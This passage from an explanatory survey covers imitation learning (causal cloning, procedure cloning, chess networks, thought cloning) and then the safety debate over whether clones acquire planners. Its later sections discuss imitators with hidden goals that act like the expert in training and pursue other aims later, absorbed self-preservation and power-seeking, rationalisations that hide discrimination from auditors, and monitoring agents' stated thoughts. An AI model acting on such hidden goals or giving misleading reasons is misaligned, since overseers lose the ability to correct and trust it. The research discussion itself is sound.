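*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot in a windy maze. The expert can see which way the robot is facing, but the clone has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. In the recordings, the compass might point east whenever an eastward gust makes the expert turn right, so the clone learns to turn right when the compass points east. When the wind changes, the clone walks into walls.

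Their method uses the diagram to find a set of inputs that blocks every misleading connection between the expert's action and the outcome. In the maze, it keeps the robot's position, joint angles and velocities, and drops the compass. They combined this with ordinary cloning, IQ-Learn (which IDIL also used) and SQIL, which rewards the clone for transitions that come from the expert's recordings. IQ-Learn and SQIL also learn from the clone's own runs. The table gives success rates after a change in the wind or, in the humanoid tasks, in the ground tremors.

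| Task | Expert | Ordinary cloning | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6% | 0% | 77.9% | 90.7% | 84.3% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 45.0% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% | 19.1% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The causal versions did much better in the first three tasks. In the last, even the expert nearly always failed. When the wind was the same as in the recordings, however, the ordinary versions of the methods that practise in the environment did about as well as the causal ones, and sometimes better, because the compass was a useful clue. A developer who tested only under those conditions would not have noticed the problem.

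The method needs a correct diagram, which Tagor and colleagues had because they built the environments. To keep the calculation manageable over a thousand steps or more, they also assume that the same diagram applies at every step and that nothing more than a few steps old influences a variable directly, even through hidden factors. The second assumption is reasonable for wind pushing on a robot, but it would be a poor one for the commuter, whose friend's text might have arrived an hour before she reached the station.

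Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, use unreliable clues about what the expert knew instead of discarding them. In their medical example, a doctor responds to a patient's underlying condition, but the record contains only noisy measurements of it, and the noise may differ between hospitals. During training, the measurements help separate the effect of the recorded state on the doctor's decision from the effect of the hidden condition. The finished policy uses only the recorded state. It picks the action the doctor would choose most often in that state if the hidden condition varied as it does in the whole population.

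This makes the policy robust to changes in measuring equipment, and in tests on partly simulated patient data, the policy did better than ordinary cloning under such changes. But it doesn't recover what the doctor knew about each patient. If 60% of the population has a condition that calls for a drug and 40% has one that doesn't, the policy gives the drug to everyone with the same recorded state. Bo and Ghassami accept that when nothing changes between training and use, a clone that includes the measurements is usually better.

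The method also needs two assumptions that the data can't fully confirm. The first is that the patient's earlier recorded state affects the doctor's decision only through the current state and the hidden condition. The second is that, once the hidden condition is known, the measurement is unrelated to the recorded state. If low blood pressure itself distorts a blood test, for example, the second assumption fails, and the policy may be wrong even with unlimited records.

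## Missing computation: imitating how the expert decided

A clone of the chess player from the first section sees everything she saw and lacks only her calculation. Her moves are hard to learn without that calculation because many rules fit a limited set of recorded moves, and most of those rules fail in new positions.

Procedure cloning, the remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, adds the calculation to the recordings. It suits experts that are programs, because a program can save its intermediate results, x₀, x₁, …, x_L, as it runs. The clone then learns

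p(a, x | s) = p(x₀|s) · p(x₁|x₀, s) · … · p(x_L|x₀, …, x_L₋₁, s) · p(a|x, s).

Taking −log of this gives a cloning loss for the action plus one term for each intermediate result. The clone can't run the expert's program when it acts, so it generates each result itself, uses it as input for the next, and then chooses an action.

### A search through a small maze

In the maze below, S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall.

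```
S  B  D
A  #  E
C  #  G
```

Moving down and moving right both bring the agent closer to G, but the way down is a dead end. Breadth-first search finds this out by exploring every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on:

- x₁: the search reaches A (by moving down) and B (by moving right).
- x₂: it reaches C from A, and D from B.
- x₃: it reaches E from D. Nothing new lies next to C.
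- x₄: it reaches G from E.

The program then traces the path back from G through E, D and B to S. The first step from S on that path is "right", so this is the expert's action. Each saved result covers the whole grid and shows which squares the search has reached, the move that reached each one, and which squares are on the path back.

An ordinary clone receives only the maze and the answer "right". If we open the square between C and G and put a wall at D, the maze looks much the same but the answer becomes "down". The search follows the same rules in both mazes. It marks any open square next to a marked one until it marks the goal, then follows the moves back. A procedure clone only has to learn these rules, and it can apply them more times in a larger maze.

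Yang and colleagues trained clones on up to 40 mazes and tested them on 10 new ones. Given enough recordings, ordinary clones solved the training mazes almost 100% of the time, but they never reached the goal on new mazes of 32 by 32 squares. A network with a built-in planning module also did badly, probably because 40 mazes were too few for it; its inventors had used 5,000. Procedure cloning reached 100% accuracy on unseen mazes.

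A more informative comparison is with a clone that trained on the same search records but predicted the search as a side task, with separate outputs for the search and the action. This helped in mazes of 16 by 16 squares but not in the larger ones. When a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through mazes, the side-task clone did about as well as the procedure clone on the training mazes but worse on new ones. Learning about the search is evidently not enough, because a network with separate outputs can memorise which action goes with which maze while it learns the search, and nothing forces the action to depend on the search.

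### Partial records

Most experts leave a less tidy record of their decisions than breadth-first search does. In a simulated sweeping task, two robot arms push a pile of particles into two bowls. The expert is a script that moves to the centre of the pile, scoops up particles and carries them to a bowl. Yang and colleagues recorded the coordinates of the point the script was heading for, and the clone learned to predict this point from the camera image before choosing a movement. With 1,000 demonstrations, 83.9% of the particles ended up in the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method. The 83.9% is the highest score during training, so it is a little high. A point to head for is closer to a short-term goal than to a calculation, so this experiment partly tests a remedy for missing goals.

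For a set of small video games, the expert was Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out hundreds of possible futures and gradually concentrates on the promising ones. A full record of the search would be a large tree that changes shape with every simulation. Yang and colleagues kept only the best line it found: an image of the game 15 steps ahead, and the actions leading there, in reverse order. Working backwards from the goal also made the path-star task easy. The clone therefore learned the result of the search but not the process that produced it. It still did better than the other clones in all five games when the test versions randomly repeated the previous action, a change the search itself handled poorly.

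So the record of how the expert decided can be incomplete, but it has to exist. Such a record is easy to get when the expert is a program, but usually impossible when the expert is a person. Somebody also has to decide what to save and in what form, which Yang and colleagues expect to take trial and error in each new field. The clone is also slower, because it generates the whole procedure before every action. If its imitation of the search doesn't finish in time, it acts at random.

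### What a chess move conveys

Chess engines let researchers measure how much is lost when the record contains only the final move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used the engine Stockfish 16 to label positions from online games, and trained networks to play without searching. One network was an ordinary clone, which learned to predict the engine's best move. A second learned to predict the value of a position, the engine's estimate of the chance of winning from it. A third learned to predict the value of each legal move. The two value networks play by comparing the predicted values of all legal moves.

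| What the network learned to predict | Puzzles solved | Rating, same number of games | Rating, same number of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move (cloning) | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Value of each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |

The ratings are in Elo points relative to the clone. A player rated 250 points higher than their opponent should score about 81% against them.

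A position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games provide about 30 times as many move values as best moves. This explains much of the third network's lead in the middle columns. But when Ruoss and colleagues gave every network 40 million examples, the clone still trailed the other two by about 250 points.

They suspect that the clone's labels contain too little information. Suppose the best move in one position wins 61% of the time and the second best wins 60%, while in another position the figures are 61% and 5%. The label is just the best move in both cases, so it doesn't show the clone that playing the second-best move is nearly harmless in the first position and disastrous in the second. The clone's labels also took more computation to produce, because the engine evaluated every legal move for 50 milliseconds to find the best one, while the value of a position took a single evaluation.

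The comparison isn't entirely fair to cloning, because the value networks examine each legal move separately and so do about 30 times as much computation per turn. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, describe this as a search one move deep. They also trained all three kinds of network on smaller sets of games, and the result for position values was reversed. With 100,000 games, their clone was rated 1467, the network that predicted position values 1078, and the one that predicted move values 1521. The advantage of values over moves therefore seems to depend on the amount of data or on details of the training.

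Even the value of every move does not reveal the expert's plan. In one game, the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained had a move that forced checkmate in three and another that forced it in five, and both counted as certain wins. A network without memory can switch between winning plans on each turn and never finish the game, so they let Stockfish choose the move in overwhelmingly won positions.

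### Learning from the whole distribution of moves

Ruoss and colleagues guess that cloning would largely catch up if the network learned the engine's full distribution over moves instead of only the best one. They didn't test this, but their results for AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero offer an indirect check. Each engine uses a network with two outputs. One learns how often the engine's tree search visited each move, and the other learns to predict the result of the game. When Ruoss and colleagues switched off the search, AlphaZero was rated 1777 with the first output and 1992 with the second, while Leela was rated 2292 and 2418.

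The gaps are 215 and 126 points, so learning from full distributions may narrow the gap without closing it. Some of the remaining gap could again come from extra computation, since using the second output means running the network once for every legal move.

The strongest searchless network of 2026, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), also learns from visit counts. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adjusts its attention to how pieces move. It raised Leela's playing strength by more than 100 points. That gain came from a better network design, so it doesn't show whether visit counts are a better target than single moves.

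*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) argues that even visit counts are a poor target for a network that will play without search. An engine might favour a sacrifice because it will calculate every later move precisely. A network that can't do this may play the same sacrifice, miss the right follow-up moves and be left a piece down. A searchless network also reaches positions that rarely occur in games played with search, which is the usual problem of compounding error.

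They trained the released Chessformer network further on games against itself, with a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network had rated highly. After 2,000 training steps, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its success rate at finding checkmate in four moves rose from 77% to 81%. Its rating rose by about 12 points, with a margin of error of 8. The mismatch exists in principle, but 2,000 steps of correcting it made little difference to playing strength.

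The solution was the original network's second choice in 71% of the puzzles it failed. The extra training mostly recovered these near misses, and recovered no puzzles where the original network had given the solution a probability below about 5%. Training a clone on only the single best move does less to preserve the probability of good alternatives than training it on a distribution over moves.

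A version that learned only from puzzles solved 96.8% of them, yet its rating fell by 258 points, so the ratings in the comparison by Ruoss and colleagues deserve more weight than the puzzle scores. Ratings have problems too, since the largest network in that study reached 2895 against people in online blitz but only 2299 against other programs. Miłosz and colleagues avoid calling such networks grandmaster-level because nobody has tested them at slower time controls.

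### Learning the moves that would follow

Another option is to record what the expert expects to happen next. Ye and colleagues trained a network to predict Stockfish's next four moves, two for each side, along with the positions between them. The network uses discrete diffusion, starting with blanks in place of the moves and positions and filling them in over 20 rounds. The first move can still change as the network works out the later ones. After the last round, the network plays the first move.

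With 10,000 training games, this network chose the same move as Stockfish 41.3% of the time, compared with 22.1% for an ordinary clone. Its rating was 1728, compared with 1075 for the clone and 1186 for a player that added tree search to trained networks. When the network predicted only the later moves, without the positions, its accuracy fell to 15.1%, presumably because it is hard to guess a move without working out what the board will look like. An ordinary transformer that wrote out the same moves and positions from left to right reached only 27.4%, so the way of generating the line also mattered.

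Some of the improvement may come from the 20 rounds of computation. But unlike procedure cloning, the method doesn't need access to the engine's internal computation. Ye and colleagues built each line by querying Stockfish for its best move, playing that move on the board and querying again. Anyone who can query an expert repeatedly could collect such data, even if the expert can't explain any of the moves.

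Human players are harder to predict than engines. A version of Chessformer that Monroe and colleagues trained on human games predicts 57.1% of moves in online blitz. Besides the current position and both players' ratings, it receives the previous seven positions, because people form plans that their earlier moves may reveal. People leave no log of their calculations, but they can say what they are thinking.

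### Thoughts in words

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, propose training on recordings of people who think out loud while they act, such as players who narrate their video games. At each step t, the record contains an observation oₜ, a thought in words, written hₜ here, and an action aₜ. One part of the clone learns to produce the thought and another learns to act on it. With m for the task, the loss at each step is

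−α log π(hₜ | m, o₁, …, oₜ, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁) − log π(aₜ | m, o₁, …, oₜ, hₜ).

The second term is the usual cloning loss with the thought as an extra input. The weight of the thoughts is α, which Hu and Clune set to 2.

Hu and Clune tested the idea with synthetic thoughts rather than human ones. In their simulated world of nine rooms, an agent that sees only the 49 squares in front of it has to carry out instructions, such as finding one object and putting it next to another. The expert was a program that solves these tasks with hand-written rules. They translated its internal state into sentences such as "open red door to explore" and recorded a million episodes. They also added occasional bursts of random thoughts and actions to imitate the noise in real commentary.

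The thought clone learned faster than an ordinary clone and finished with a higher success rate. Its lead grew on tasks that were longer or more complicated than those in training. A network of almost the same design, but with no training on the thoughts, did worse than the thought clone, so the advantage didn't come from having a larger network. When the thought clone received the solver's correct thoughts during a test, it succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest tasks, so most of its remaining failures came from not thinking of the right thing to do.

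In an early version, the part that chose actions always received the correct thoughts from the recordings during training. In use, the agent sometimes had a wrong thought and then swung between wrong plans, because it had never practised recovering from such mistakes. Switching abruptly to the agent's own thoughts produced nonsense. Hu and Clune solved the problem by gradually replacing the correct thoughts with the agent's own during training. Adding thoughts to a clone's input evidently gives it another way to drift from the expert's recordings.

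### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

Most text comes without commentary. Ruan and colleagues, whose results on mathematical web pages appeared in the first section, use a language model to guess what the writer was thinking. They divide each page into passages of about eight sentences. For each passage X, GPT-4o-mini reads X and the text before it, then writes a thought Z that supplies missing background and reasoning.

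A smaller model then trains on both the thoughts and the passages, with special markers separating the two. In a random half of cases, the thought comes before the passage, which teaches the model to think and then write. In the other half, the thought comes after, which teaches the model to infer thoughts from text.

The table shows the scores on two sets of maths problems. MATH contains competition problems and GSM8K contains simpler word problems.

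| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Many more pages, without repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| The original pages, rewritten step by step | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The second row used about 17 times as much original text as the others, so the inferred thoughts helped more than the extra text did.

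Ruan and colleagues also wanted a model to improve without a stronger teacher. Their algorithm is a form of expectation-maximisation, the method that separated a driver's intentions in an earlier section. After a short start on thoughts from GPT-4o-mini, the model writes four candidate thoughts for each passage. It gives each one the weight

w = p(Z) p(X|Z) / q(Z|X),

where p(Z) is the probability of the thought before the passage appears, p(X|Z) is the probability of the passage given the thought, and q(Z|X) is the probability that the model would propose this thought after reading the passage. All three also depend on the preceding text. The program picks one candidate at random in proportion to the weights, trains a new model on the chosen thoughts, and repeats the process with the new model.

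Suppose a passage reads "17 × 23 = 391". One candidate thought is that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51. It has p(Z) = 0.02 and makes the passage easy to predict, with p(X|Z) = 0.9. Another is that the multiplication is easy, which has p(Z) = 0.04 but p(X|Z) = 0.05. These probabilities are far larger than real ones. If the model was equally likely to propose either thought, with q = 0.1, the weights are 0.18 and 0.02, so the program picks the first thought 90% of the time.

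MATH scores rose for three rounds, or four when the researchers also fine-tuned each model on example problems. Choosing among more candidates also helped. GSM8K scores fell over the rounds unless the models had this fine-tuning. Ruan and colleagues suspect that so much mathematical text made the models worse at understanding ordinary language.

### Whether the thought produced the action

In the maze and in Hu and Clune's simulated rooms, the recorded steps led to the expert's actions, apart from the noise that Hu and Clune added, because the researchers took those steps from the program's workings. A person's commentary may not describe how they actually decided, and Hu and Clune warn that a clone could learn false but persuasive rationalisations from it.

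Suppose a loan officer turns down everyone from a certain district and writes "income too low" in each file. The applicants there are mostly poor, so the reason usually looks plausible. A clone trained on the files will learn to write "income too low" and then refuse the loan. Its loss will be low because the written reason predicts the decision very well, whether or not it caused the decision. Someone who checks the clone's written reasons for discrimination will find no sign of it.

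Inferred thoughts are even less likely to match the real ones. Ruan and colleagues call their inferred thoughts a proxy for human thoughts and judge them by how much they help the model. They give more weight to thoughts that help the model predict the passage. If the writer of "17 × 23 = 391" used a calculator, the true thought was "I'll use the calculator", which does nothing to help a model arrive at 391. Long multiplication would still get more weight, and it is also more useful to learn for a model without a calculator.

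One of their tests suggests that a thought doesn't have to belong to its passage. In this test, the training data mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages, and no markers separated the two. The model scored 22.4% on MATH, not far below the full method's 25.4%, but 20.2% on GSM8K, compared with 33.6%. The missing markers may explain part of the difference, because the model trained with the full method dropped to 20.3% on MATH and 23.0% on GSM8K when it had to reason in ordinary text without them.

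In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, training on answers written with the solution in view did serious damage. GPT-4o-mini was also given each passage before explaining it, yet training on its thoughts helped the model used by Ruan and colleagues. A likely reason is that this model could hardly solve any problems before training, so learning an idealised account of reasoning could do it little harm. Kim and colleagues' model already had effective habits of checking and backtracking that it could lose.

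Researchers can separately test whether the clone's own thoughts produce its actions. In the maze they do by design, because the clone reads its action off the last picture of the search. Hu and Clune's clone sees the observations as well as the thought, so it could in principle ignore the thought. They found that it almost always announced an action, such as picking something up, before doing it. That alone is weak evidence, since the thought and the action could both follow from the observations. The test with the solver's thoughts gives stronger evidence, because replacing the clone's thoughts with better ones changed what it did.

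They also used this to block certain acts, such as picking up any ball, that they declared forbidden only after training. They stopped the agent whenever it stated in its thoughts that it was going to do one, which prevented almost all of the forbidden acts. This would not work on the loan officer's clone, which never mentions the district in its thoughts. To expose that clone, someone would have to change the district in a file but not the income, and see whether the decision changed while the stated reason was still about the applicant's finances.

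## Whether a clone acquires a planning process of its own

A clone might learn to plan even if nobody records the expert's plans. If an expert chooses actions by planning, the easiest way to predict those actions may be to plan as well. David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that this could be dangerous, in three steps:

1. A flexible model that favours simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, and that process involves planning.
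2. The approximation won't be exact.
3. The model may therefore contain a planner with aims that the human doesn't have. Such a planner would probably have instrumental goals, meaning things that help with almost any aim, such as money or freedom from interference.

In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited number of steps ahead, and a model cloning that person infers the same kind of planning without the limit. Any expert, human or not, whose decisions look like the result of long-term planning raises the same issue.

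Krueger was unsure how much this matters, and gave three reasons it might not. The human may know things the model doesn't, so the model's solution may look very different from the human's. The errors may be harmless. Developers could also restrict the model so that it can't learn to plan.

### A planner without the expert's limit

Suppose a fruit picker rents an orchard for a few days at a time. Picking by hand earns her €10 a day. She can also spend a day fetching a ladder and then earn €25 a day, or spend four days building a machine and then earn €100 a day.

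| Length of lease | By hand | With the ladder | With the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | €10 | €0 | €0 |
| 2 days | €20 | €25 | €0 |
| 3 days | €30 | €50 | €0 |
| 10 days | €100 | €225 | €600 |

Each morning, she chooses whatever will earn the most over the next three days, or until the lease ends if that is sooner. Her recorded leases all last one to three days. One clone learns her rule, and another learns it without the three-day limit. Both pick by hand on one-day leases and fetch the ladder on longer ones, as she does, so both have a loss of zero.

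On a ten-day lease, the first clone fetches the ladder, as she would, because the machine would earn nothing in the next three days, while the other clone builds the machine.

Three claims about a clone are easy to confuse: that it matches the expert's actions, that it plans, and that it plans for the same ends. A lookup table with five entries would match all of the picker's recorded actions without planning. The clone that builds the machine also matches them, and it does plan, but whether it shares her ends depends on why she plans only three days ahead. If she can't think further ahead, she may be delighted with the machine. If she doesn't care what happens after three days, the clone has given up three days of earnings for something she doesn't value.

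Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that a clone matches the expert, we have to compare their actions in the situations the clone will meet in use, which here include ten-day leases. Success on unfamiliar tasks suggests that a clone plans, but a good set of habits might also succeed. Evidence of planning is more convincing if we can find a representation of a later step inside the clone, change it, and see the present choice change. To show that the clone has the same ends as the expert, we need situations in which different ends would lead to different actions. Some ambiguity will remain whatever the clone does, as an earlier section explained.

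### Why training might produce a planner

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), gives several reasons to expect Krueger's first step to hold in some cases. One is compression. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up more space than a short program that can solve any maze, so training that favours simple models may produce the program even if the training data contain only one maze.

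Variety also favours planning. Hubinger and colleagues imagine that training has a fixed amount of effort, P, to spend on N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. It can build in habits for each situation, or spend f(x) on a general ability to search for good actions, which adds x in every situation. The total for each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose training takes 100 units of effort to produce each unit of search ability. With 10 kinds of situation, the same effort could produce 10 units of habit in each, so habits are the better use of it. With 1,000 kinds, it could produce only 0.1 units of habit in each, so search is better. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it leaves out the time that searching takes when the trained system runs.

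They also suggest that predicting people may require a model to have something like human judgement, which it could then reuse for its own planning. But training changes a model in small steps, and a partly formed planner may be no more useful than no planner. The path-star task showed how serious this obstacle can be.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, one of the engines from the previous section, is a good test case because its network is close to a clone of a planner. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a version trained on the results of an earlier version's tree search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They switched off the external search, so the network had to choose a move from the board alone.

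They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should have some representation of the rook move before it moves the knight.

The network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that affected the best move, ran the network on both boards, and copied the activity for one square from the changed board into the run on the original. Copying the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Other squares had much smaller effects, except for the changed square and the square where the first move lands.

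They also found a connection that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one connection to zero had an effect large enough to lower a probability of 50% to below 18%. Finally, they trained a simple program to read the player's next move from the network's internal activity, and it was right 92% of the time. On an untrained network, a similar program found the square where that move would land only 15% of the time.

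The interventions changed the network's choice, which is strong evidence that it looks ahead in some positions. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares different lines of play, but *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does so varies a lot between positions.

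### When the network finds the move but doesn't play it

The network can look ahead and still not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after a middle layer but not after the last. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and found the same signs of look-ahead in them, with somewhat smaller effects.

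The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers favour safe play. After they adjusted its internal activity to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

On a general set of puzzles, the adjusted network solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but also 34.4% of those that the original network hadn't solved at any layer. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so some of the improvement may come from making the network more likely to play sacrifices in general. The higher rate on forgotten puzzles still supports the idea that a preference for cautious moves was overriding solutions the network had found.

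Sandmann and colleagues gave the forgotten puzzles to the expert, the tree search used in training, and its first choice was the correct move in 99.4% of them. So the clone plans in these positions but fails to match the expert. This supports Krueger's second step, that the copy will be inexact, although here the error makes the clone more cautious than the expert.

### From chess to people

The chess results show that training a network on a planner's choices can produce look-ahead inside it, but not how often this happens when the expert is a person. Leela's expert was a program that searched before every move in a game with a fixed goal and a fully visible board, whereas people often act from habit and their goals vary. Jenner and colleagues also point out that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

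Some evidence comes from language models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to settle on "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a".

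Researchers tested whether Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters chose "a" or "an" to fit the word they were about to write. The smallest always chose "a", while the largest usually chose "an" when it was correct. Switching off the features that represented the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. On rhyming couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time, but they seldom used the rhyme to shape the rest of the line. All these models are small by current standards. They had also been instruction-tuned, so the results don't isolate the effect of imitating human text.

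*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that, in three families of models, information compatible with a plan appeared at line breaks in larger models, but its presence didn't mean that the models used it. Being able to read a future word from a model's internal activity is therefore weak evidence of planning.

### Would training remove the wrong planner?

A clone that learns to plan may not keep a planner that differs dangerously from the expert's. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a good imitator of humans is very unlikely to cause human extinction, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would be imitating humans terribly, so training it to imitate well should steer it away from this.

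They read Krueger as claiming that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so the model may learn the simpler one. They object mainly that the model has to fit all of its data. Even very thorough people, such as researchers who spend hours on the wording of a paper, don't first take over the world to make sure they succeed. A model that predicted human behaviour in most situations and perfect planning in a few would be needlessly complicated.

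Suppose that, in the fruit picker example, leaving out the three-day limit makes the clone's program 10 bits shorter. A standard way to favour simplicity halves a program's probability for every extra bit, so the unlimited planner starts out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as the correct one. Recordings of short leases never change this ratio. Suppose also that, on the first morning of a ten-day lease, each planner gives its own choice a probability of 99% and the other's 1%. Each recording of such a morning in which the picker fetches the ladder multiplies the odds in favour of the correct planner by 99. After two of these recordings, the correct planner is nearly ten times as likely as the unlimited one.

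Krueger later clarified that the worry was about superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler than human planning because it lacks human quirks. A neural network might suddenly learn to plan, learn the human limits only later, and be dangerous in between. This is possible, but a network at that stage would still predict long tasks badly, so its developers would have a reason to keep training it.

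Cohen and Hutter also respond to the argument that any model able to simulate human planning contains a planner that could take over. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and outputs only a plan, which has no effect until something carries it out. A novelist can work out how a character would rob a bank without robbing one. This is a good reason not to treat evidence that a clone plans as evidence that it has goals of its own.

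It is harder to rule out a planner that imitates the expert during training to pursue its own aims later. This planner would fit the recordings perfectly, so adding more of them wouldn't help. Cohen and Hutter argue that its only useful job in training would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. A fixed "yes" could do the same, so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, since it depends on the design of the network and is weaker when the planner and the imitating part share parameters.

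### What a critic can still contest

Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on assumptions about the data, the clone's errors and the way people use it.

The data have to show what humans would do in the situations the clone will face. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that nobody has been able to gain total control over humanity, so we have no data on what people would do with that ability. Another commenter replied that most people lose interest in more wealth and power well before that point, and that a good imitator would too. The first commenter agreed that imitation is probably safe, but mainly because imitators won't become extremely powerful.

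The objection seems right about the evidence. We can learn a lot from history about how people pursue power when others can resist them, but much less about what they would do if nobody could. The objection does less to weaken the claim about extinction, since someone who seized power would usually still want other people around.

Human data also contain plenty of bad behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that models trained on human text may absorb goals such as self-preservation and power-seeking, and can act faster and on a larger scale than the people they learned from. This danger doesn't require any error in the imitation, so it doesn't depend on Krueger's second step.

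The clone's errors must also stay small in new situations. Suppose the expert would never take a certain action, but the clone gives it a probability of one in 10,000. This adds only about 0.0001 to the loss at each step, but over a million decisions the clone will take the action about 100 times. Cohen and Hutter could reply that an occasional odd action is very different from a long, competent plan to take over, and that a clone that usually behaves like a human would soon abandon such a plan.

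But an error could also persist once it begins. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study an idealised imitator that considers every possible program and favours short ones. For each program that imitates the expert, there is another that does the same until some new event happens and then pursues a different goal. No amount of data from before the event can separate the two, because they make identical predictions until then. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program's length, the second program remains about a millionth as probable as the first.

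This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter, who argue that such a model would be needlessly complicated but don't claim that its probability is zero. If the clone only imitates, a one-in-a-million chance of switching may be acceptable, but it is less acceptable with millions of copies.

A clone's behaviour also depends on how its moves are chosen. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on online chess games by players rated no higher than 1000. When it almost always chose its most probable move, it played at a rating of around 1500, because different players make different mistakes and the most popular move is often a good one. It no longer played like any of the people it had learned from. This shows that a clone's abilities aren't limited to those of its experts, though it doesn't imply that the clone has different goals.

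A reader commenting on Krueger's post made the related argument that if a second program, called a discriminator, can distinguish the imitator from the human, it should notice when the imitator does something the human wouldn't, such as violently taking over an AI laboratory. Krueger replied that developers who build such systems in the coming decades may not have a discriminator that good.

### When reinforcement learning follows imitation

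Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation. They consider long-term planning agents trained by reinforcement learning much more dangerous, because their training rewards them for competence, no matter how unlike a human they become.

Leading language models are trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original clone. Cohen and colleagues show why this penalty may not keep the model's behaviour human. It depends on how surprising the new behaviour would be coming from the clone, so it discourages rare behaviour but doesn't forbid it. Making a one-in-a-million behaviour certain adds a penalty of only about 14, since e¹⁴ is roughly a million. If the limit for a whole episode is 20, reinforcement learning could therefore turn the unlikely program that switches goals into the model's normal behaviour.

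One experiment tested part of this idea with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. One copy played a student, and another was trained by reinforcement learning to play a teacher, with a reward for positive student replies. With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program that scored the mood of its replies counted this as neutral and gave it half marks. In comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5 chose the original model's teaching 88.7% of the time.

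In the experiment, reinforcement learning amplified silence, a simple behaviour that would be very rare in human conversations, even with a limit on how far the model could move from the clone. Staying silent is not the same as planning to take over the world, and the theorem applies to an idealised learner that nobody could build.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that considers every explanation of the data that is still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If one plausible explanation gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it. When the explanations disagree, the resulting probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a human for help the rest of the time. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* describes these requests as a way to limit what an unwanted planner inside an imitator could achieve.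 Nobody yet knows how to do this efficiently with large neural networks.

Even a perfect clone could lose the expert's limits in later training. If the fruit picker's clone had learned her three-day horizon exactly, rewarding it for its total earnings on ten-day leases would still teach it to build the machine.
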